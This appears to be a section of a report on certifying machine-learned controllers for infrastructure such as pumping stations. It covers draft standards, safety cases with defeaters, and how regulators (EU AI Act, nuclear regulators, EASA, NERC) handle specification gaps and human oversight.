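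The draft standard adds a development process for the machine-learned part of a system and leaves the surrounding standards in place. Developers validate the requirements for this part, including their completeness, and then verify that the data and the trained model meet them. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers have to check in the whole system whether the installed model still behaves like the trained one, because they can't fully judge this from individual pieces of software or hardware.

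The first edition of ED-324 covers only models that learn from labelled examples and no longer change in service. It applies only to functions at level C or below, which excludes those whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. It does not cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train the Fadhili agents, but EUROCAE plans to publish a report in June 2027 on what the standard would need to include to cover it. Human factors are also out of scope, and a separate report on them is due at the end of 2026. Pilots' knowledge therefore has to be written into the requirements for the whole aircraft before work under ED-324 begins.

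Without waiting for the standard, the American manufacturer Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots, and agreed with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, on the evidence needed to certify it. Collins described the training data, the test results and the operational design domain (the stated conditions in which the network is meant to work). The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the suggestion. This case is a useful precedent for advisory software, but is of little help in deciding how to certify a network that runs a pump by itself.

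### Safety cases

Many standards and regulators call for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and says that regulators often require one before they certify a system. A safety case has an advantage over a checklist because it shows what each piece of evidence is supposed to prove.

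For the basin with one pump, the top claim is that the basin doesn't overflow under the learned controller. It depends on five others:

| Claim | Evidence | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The network runs the pump at every reading from 4.4 m to 5 m | Verifier's proof | None |
| 2. If claims 1, 3, 4 and 5 hold, the level never exceeds 5 m | Proof of the invariant | None |
| 3. The reading matches the water level | Calibration record | Foam may freeze the reading |
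| 4. The pump always moves at least 0.5 m³/s | Flow test in May | Leaves may block the screen |
| 5. No more than 0.5 m³/s flows in | Calculation of the sewer's capacity | None |

Formal proof supports claims 1 and 2 as well as any evidence could. Claim 4 is still an unsupported assumption, because a test in May does not show how much the pump moves in November. Claim 4 is false on the night the screen clogs, although both proofs remain valid. A flow meter or a rake would therefore strengthen this case more than a better proof would.

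Published verification methods often rely on assumptions that would need their own claims. In *Verification of deciding requirements*, Gleirscher and Calinescu give guidance for proving that a controller keeps people safe around a factory robot. The proof holds if the sensors work dependably, the robot reacts to a stop signal within milliseconds and the trained operator behaves within reasonable limits, with "no outrageous or miraculous operator behaviour". They recommend testing the controller in a real setting to check these assumptions. Someone who works next to the robot could say what counts as outrageous when work is busy.

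The semantic gap also weakens safety cases. According to *Safe AI* (2022), it leads to inadequate criteria for acceptable safety and reduces confidence that the statements in a case reflect how safe the system is.

### Recording doubts as defeaters

People who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that supports their claims. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The official review severely criticized its safety case. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, and the contractor had left many hazards unresolved.

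To counter this, some engineers record doubts in the safety case itself. They call each one a defeater, and they distinguish defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. For the pump's capacity, these might be:

- "Last November the pump moved only 0.4 m³/s" contradicts the claim.
- "The meter in the flow test was out of calibration" attacks the evidence.
- "The screen was clean during the test" accepts the evidence but attacks the step from there to the claim.

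A defeater stays in the case until somebody answers it or signs off on the remaining risk. The station's owner could answer the doubt about the screen by repeating the test with leaves on the screen, or by installing a flow meter that raises an alarm below 0.5 m³/s.

Written assumptions are also a convenient way to bring in operators' knowledge. A night operator who reads "the pump always moves at least 0.5 m³/s" can note that this isn't true in autumn. Whoever writes the safety case has to give her the chance to review the assumptions, preferably before the design is final.

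Bloomfield and Rushby, two computer scientists, made the search for defeaters a central part of their method, Assurance 2.0. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes software that checks cases written by this method for inconsistent statements, inadequate claims and invalid evidence, because reviewing even a moderately complex system by hand takes a long time. Such software could detect that claim 4 contains "always" and that its only evidence is a single test, but it would need more information to connect the test with leaves. The number of defeaters a team has answered can also mislead, because a team that answered all ten doubts it raised may have missed others.

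### Does following the process show completeness?

Critics object that standards mostly prescribe activities, and that a company can carry out all of them and still miss a requirement. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) similarly notes that the tables in IEC 61508 that match methods to safety integrity levels don't cover AI, and that safety standards define no metrics for how effective the measures are. An assessor can therefore confirm that a team used a recommended method, but can't tell how many faults or omissions remain.

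The FAA has a similar concern about ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it objects to the emphasis on the development process and would rather evaluate the delivered system. It wants evidence of the trained model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs, among other things. This would make it harder to certify a poor model with good paperwork. But someone still has to define which inputs are valid. If the station's engineers define them as level readings between 0 and 5.5 m, a reading frozen at 2 m by foam is valid, and the data can cover all valid inputs without including any foam.

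Defenders of the existing process reply that it is still worth following, since no kind of evidence can show that requirements are complete. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that autonomy doesn't subvert established safety processes, but that these processes need additional methods where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Defenders can also point out that a HAZOP, a review with pilots or a search for triggering conditions gives people who know about a problem an occasion to mention it, which testing the finished product doesn't do unless someone invites them to choose the tests.

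The critics and the defenders are both largely right. An owner shouldn't take the certificate as evidence that the requirements are complete. The process is still useful, but how useful depends on details that an assessor may regard as formalities. A HAZOP report can't show that the team thought of everything, but it normally lists who attended. If no one on the list has worked nights at the station, the assessor has a good reason to ask for another session.

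## What regulators ask of AI controllers in infrastructure

An assessor who sees that no night operator attended a hazard study can ask for another session, but the law determines whether the owner must hold one. At the end of 2026, few laws deal specifically with AI controllers in infrastructure, and the main parts of the most relevant one do not apply yet. Most of what authorities have published is advice, a proposal, or a report that they explicitly say is not an official position. Older safety rules still apply to the owner, whatever software runs the plant.

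For the specification gap, the relevant questions are whether regulators require anyone to check the specification with the people who run the plant or to keep checking the domain assumptions after approval, and whether a formal proof would change what the owner has to do.

### The joint guidance on operational technology

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published the most direct advice, voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). CISA and ASD's ACSC were the lead authors. The NSA, an American intelligence agency that took part, announced the guidance in a press release (NSA, 2025).

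The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decisions. They cite safety and delays, and warn that when AI acts on the process directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The advice doesn't forbid such control, so the reinforcement-learning agents at the Fadhili gas plant don't necessarily conflict with it. Where AI changes the control logic, the agencies want a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state to bring in a person.

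Regulators are stricter about language models, which their guidance says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT) because they can fabricate plausible but false information. It's less clear what counts as a safety decision. In the simulated acetone plant, an owner might argue that only the interlocks made safety decisions, but the language model chose a permitted setpoint that drained a leaking vessel faster. Language models have improved a lot in the year since the guidance appeared, but even a better model can't account for foam that nobody has told it about.

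Owners should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as when the AI system's outputs fall below a safety limit, and their safety procedures should explain how to bypass the system. At the pumping station, a threshold on the controller's output would not help on a night with foam, because the controller receives a believable reading and responds to it correctly. Comparing that reading with one from a second level sensor of a different type would reveal the problem, if somebody had thought to install one.

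CISA and ASD's ACSC write that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in data and that capturing them takes the expertise of OT operators, but they don't describe how to collect this expertise. They recommend training staff to check AI outputs by other means, including human senses, much as Christiansen's chief engineers smelled fuel leaks that the monitoring system missed. The agencies' fictional example, an AI system that predicts generator failures, lists the operations team as a stakeholder. The system's safety and security requirements are to protect the data, stay below 80% of the network's bandwidth and keep false alarms rare, and none of them concerns how the generator behaves.

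The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly written for IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for infrastructure. The three documents they list come from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, and all concern security. Following them would make a controller harder to tamper with, but would not help its owner learn that leaves block the screen.

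### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its list of high-risk systems includes safety components used in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them so that the necessary standards and support would be ready (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026).

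According to the law firm DLA Piper, the new start dates for the duties are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws. Until the relevant date, an owner can install a high-risk controller without meeting these duties.

Many learned controllers may never fall under these duties. The list mentions the supply of water, and it's unclear whether that includes sewage. For a drinking-water station, whether the duties apply depends on whether the controller is a "safety component", a term the 2026 amendment narrowed. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an AI system now serves a safety function if its intended purpose includes preventing or mitigating risks to health and safety. Systems used solely for purposes such as performance, optimization or efficiency, in aspects unrelated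 to safety, don't count.

A vendor would probably describe a learned pump controller as a way to save electricity. The high-risk rules might then not apply to it, though they would apply to a network that decides when to close the inlet gate. But a controller that saves electricity by filling the basin to 5 m also uses up the margin that gave people time to react. An authority could therefore cite the word "solely" and object that such a controller does more than optimize. The Commission or a court will probably have to decide which controllers count as high-risk.

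For systems that do qualify, Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. The Act also requires providers to address known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and to use data that reflect the setting where the system will run. It does not explicitly require them to consult the operators of a particular plant. Anyone who has worked nights at the station could foresee the foam, but a provider in another country could honestly say that it was not foreseeable.

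After installation, providers must monitor how their systems perform, and the plant's owner must tell the provider about any risks it discovers. The night operator's knowledge can reach the developers this way if she recognizes that the problem is with the AI system and her employer reports it.

### Nuclear regulators in the United States, Britain and Canada

Nuclear regulators can regulate AI controllers without an AI law, because plant operators must already demonstrate that they control the risks of whatever they install. In Britain, the licensee (the company that holds the site license) has to show in a safety case that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. This duty sets a goal but doesn't prescribe a method, so it applies to neural networks as well as to conventional equipment such as valves.

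The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that it examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the largest group of guides with gaps covers periodic testing, monitoring and surveillance that people carry out by hand. This work would reveal a false assumption after approval.

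The Fierce Network opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* criticizes the commission for having no AI-specific rules even though four American reactors already use AI in live operation. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI controls the reactors. But general rules help with the specification gap only if someone works out how they apply to a learned controller.

In 2024 the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which they describe as neither requirements nor guidance. The paper sorts AI systems by how much autonomy they have and how serious a failure would be. Systems that are high on both counts, such as AI-optimized control and protection, are the hardest cases because people may not be able to check an output before the system acts on it. The AI then has to work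 properly, or a more robust system has to limit the damage.

The regulators say that no method exists for quantifying the probability that an AI component fails, and that testing alone can't provide significant assurance for most AI systems. The float switch calculation needed a maximum probability of failure, so a similar calculation isn't possible for an AI component. The regulators suggest using the simplest possible technology alongside the AI to keep unknown failures from causing harm.

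They also show how an AI system with no safety function can affect safety. In their example, the system analyzes maintenance data for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each trip may shut down the reactor, and the protection systems have to act more often than they should. Someone on the maintenance crew might know which of the omitted jobs had prevented the trips.

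Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) comes closest to describing the specification gap. Its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes discussions with companies about two proposed uses of AI, both for categorizing images, for instance to find defects in radiographs. ONR points out that when requirements are incomplete, a risk assessment has no clear reference point, which makes failures difficult to identify. If the station's requirements don't cover surges, a surge to the treatment works doesn't count as a failure.

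ONR considers both AI expertise and detailed knowledge of the application essential for writing the specification correctly. It expects subject-matter experts to help define the training data, validate the system, watch it in operation and override it. These experts could be operators, but a licensee could also assign design engineers.

On monitoring, ONR warns that both planned upgrades and unplanned shifts in the data can invalidate earlier assurance. Not every change justifies repeating all the assurance work, so ONR wants a method for deciding how much to revalidate. A new sensor at the pumping station would trigger this assessment if the owner's change procedure worked, but a new cleaning schedule at the dairy would not.

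ONR adds that its report is not a formal regulatory position, and neither application involved a controller. The binding duty is still the general duty to reduce risk. An inspector could use it to ask why nobody had interviewed the night shift, since an interview costs little compared with most safety measures.

### EASA's proposals for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning the AI Act's requirements into rules for aircraft and air traffic. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. Neither proposal is binding until the rulemaking is complete.

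EASA's guidance covers more kinds of AI than ED-324, the industry's draft standard. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, where the person may be far away or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) expects developers to define and validate the requirements and provide evidence that the system works within a declared operational domain. EASA acknowledges that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behavior fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as engineers do for conventional systems. The paper doesn't require pilots or air traffic controllers to take part in the validation.

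It suggests questions for authorities to put to applicants. Several would help expose a specification gap in any industry:

- What should the system not be used for?
- Does the validation evidence cover abnormal conditions and edge cases?
- How will the operator of the system detect drift and unexpected behavior after deployment?
- Is the expected human role realistic in both normal and abnormal operations?

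At the pumping station, the answer to the last question would depend on the water level, which determines how long the operator has to respond.

### Grid reliability bodies

NERC's reliability standards, which include the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for cyber security, are binding on much of the North American grid. A commentator on Energy Central notes that almost all of these standards predate the recent boom in generative AI and contain nothing for or against it, but that utilities still aren't free to use AI wherever they like. For instance, a rule that a generator must stay connected during a voltage dip applies whether its inverter runs a fixed program or a neural network.

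When a rule specifies a result, nobody needs to understand the controller to check compliance. But a misreading of the rule may be discovered only during a disturbance, as happened with the inverters in the Blue Cut fire. An AI controller could fail in the same way if its developers relied on the rule's text without talking to grid operators.

The grid organizations' publications on AI mostly treat it as an aid to people. A NERC white paper, summarized by the American Public Power Association, covers AI in real-time operations. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as a source of recommendations that help operators decide faster. Texas RE (2026), which oversees reliability in the same region, told utilities that AI is applied statistics that "supports human decisions". This description fits an advisory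 system but gives little help to a utility that wants software to switch equipment by itself. That utility would need a specification of what its operators now judge for themselves.

### What a formal proof would change

The authorities' positions on the three questions differ mainly in how much force they have:

| Source | Legal force | Must operators help validate the specification? | Must someone monitor the assumptions? | Would a proof change the demands? |
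|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint OT guidance | Voluntary | No, but it recommends using their expertise | Recommended, with thresholds for leaving AI control | No provision for it |
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 for infrastructure | No explicit duty | Providers must monitor performance | It could serve as evidence, but oversight stays mandatory |
| Nuclear regulators | Binding duty to show safety; AI papers are advisory | Expert input expected | Expected | It could support a safety case |
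| EASA | Proposed | Validation expected, operators not named | Expected | Undecided |
| NERC's CIP standards | Binding | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI |

Verifying a controller therefore does not give its owner a general exemption from regulators' requirements. The three nuclear regulators are the most open to such an exemption developing in the future. They write that it would currently be very hard to justify AI in some applications where failure has severe consequences, but that engineers may in time develop techniques for verifying its reliability there. Those techniques would themselves need a clear demonstration.

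Until then, a proof is probably most useful for the simple equipment around the network. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest that conventional systems could limit an AI component's inputs and outputs, so that people need to trust the whole arrangement instead of the AI. A shield that turns the pump on above 4.4 m is such a limit, and engineers need not repeat its proof each time they retrain the network.

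A proof also leaves out much of the evidence that nuclear regulators want. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out the common position of eleven organizations, including the British and Canadian regulators, and also covers machine learning. The American regulator attends the meetings but does not endorse the document for regulatory use. The task force holds that verifying and testing the finished software is not enough. It wants evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the people involved. A proof is mainly evidence about the product, so an assessor would still ask how the engineers arrived at the requirements and whether they knew enough about the plant.

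The task force also requires the licensee and the regulator to agree at the start of a project on what evidence will demonstrate safety. A licensee could use this step to settle what a proof will count for and which assumptions need other evidence. This seems more promising than presenting a finished proof and hoping the regulator will drop some tests.

The missing failure probability shows why such an agreement would need both. The proof for the basin doesn't establish how often leaves will block the screen. Suppose the station's staff have raked a badly clogged screen about twice each autumn. That figure would help the regulator judge the risk more than another proof about the network would, and it may exist only in their memory.

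Explanations of an AI system's decisions have a similar limit. Participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project concluded that explainability alone is insufficient for uses with higher safety consequences, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. For example, an explanation could accurately show that a controller left a pump off because the measured level was 2 m, even though foam hid the real level.

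### Does oversight fill the gap or hide it?

Most authorities want a person to oversee the AI, but they disagree about how much that person can achieve. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect operators to provide context, correct errors and stay in practice for emergencies. Their case is strong where the specification is incomplete, as it was when the night operator started the second pump although no document mentioned foam. Removing her because the controller has passed every check would eliminate the only safeguard that didn't depend on the documents.

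Some regulators and advisers doubt that an operator would notice an AI failure in time. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the British nuclear regulator, points out that some AI failures look exactly like correct behavior, so nobody should assume that an operator will intervene. The three nuclear regulators add that reactor operators can memorize conventional logic circuits and easily see when one misbehaves, but can't do this with a neural network. If the AI usually works well, people may stop watching it and no longer be an effective backup. EASA also writes that just putting a human in the loop is not enough.

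Human oversight can also make gaps in the specification harder to find. A safety case that includes the sentence "an operator supervises the controller" appears to cover every situation the engineers left out. This relies on the domain assumption that the operator will notice whatever the specification omits and correct it in time. Few reviewers would accept that assumption if it were written out in full, but the shorter sentence sounds like an ordinary precaution.

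If the night-shift operator at the pumping station steps in to prevent an overflow, her success may count as evidence that the controller is safe. ONR suggests strict controls during early operation, which owners could relax where experience shows that they are unnecessarily onerous. This works if operators count the AI's mistakes, as they can when it sorts objects in front of them. At the pumping station, a year without an overflow is a reason to end the night shift only if the record also shows that the operator never had to step in.

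Much of the disagreement disappears once the kind of AI system is specified. With advisory software such as Evonik's COMPAS, operators still run the process, usually have time to think and can reject a bad recommendation. Their oversight can compensate for many of the software's shortcomings, although Adelard warns that bad advice on a critical decision could still be dangerous. The sceptics have the better case when a neural network controls a pump directly, because the operator has less practice and less time. Adelard recommends that the nuclear industry develop and try out its methods on systems with at most limited control before it attempts full autonomy.

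Regulators could make oversight easier to judge by asking what the operator has to do. ONR wants people and AI to have clearly defined roles and decision limits. The three nuclear regulators ask how anyone will recognize the need to intervene, how the handover works and when the AI may take control again. For the foam, an answer might be: "If the level reading stays flat while the inlet meter shows more than 0.1 m³/s, an alarm sounds and the operator starts the second pump within five minutes." Engineers can test whether she has the alarm, the controls and the time to do this. If they can only write "the operator will notice", they have found a part of the specification that exists only in her head, and they should talk to her before the controller takes over.
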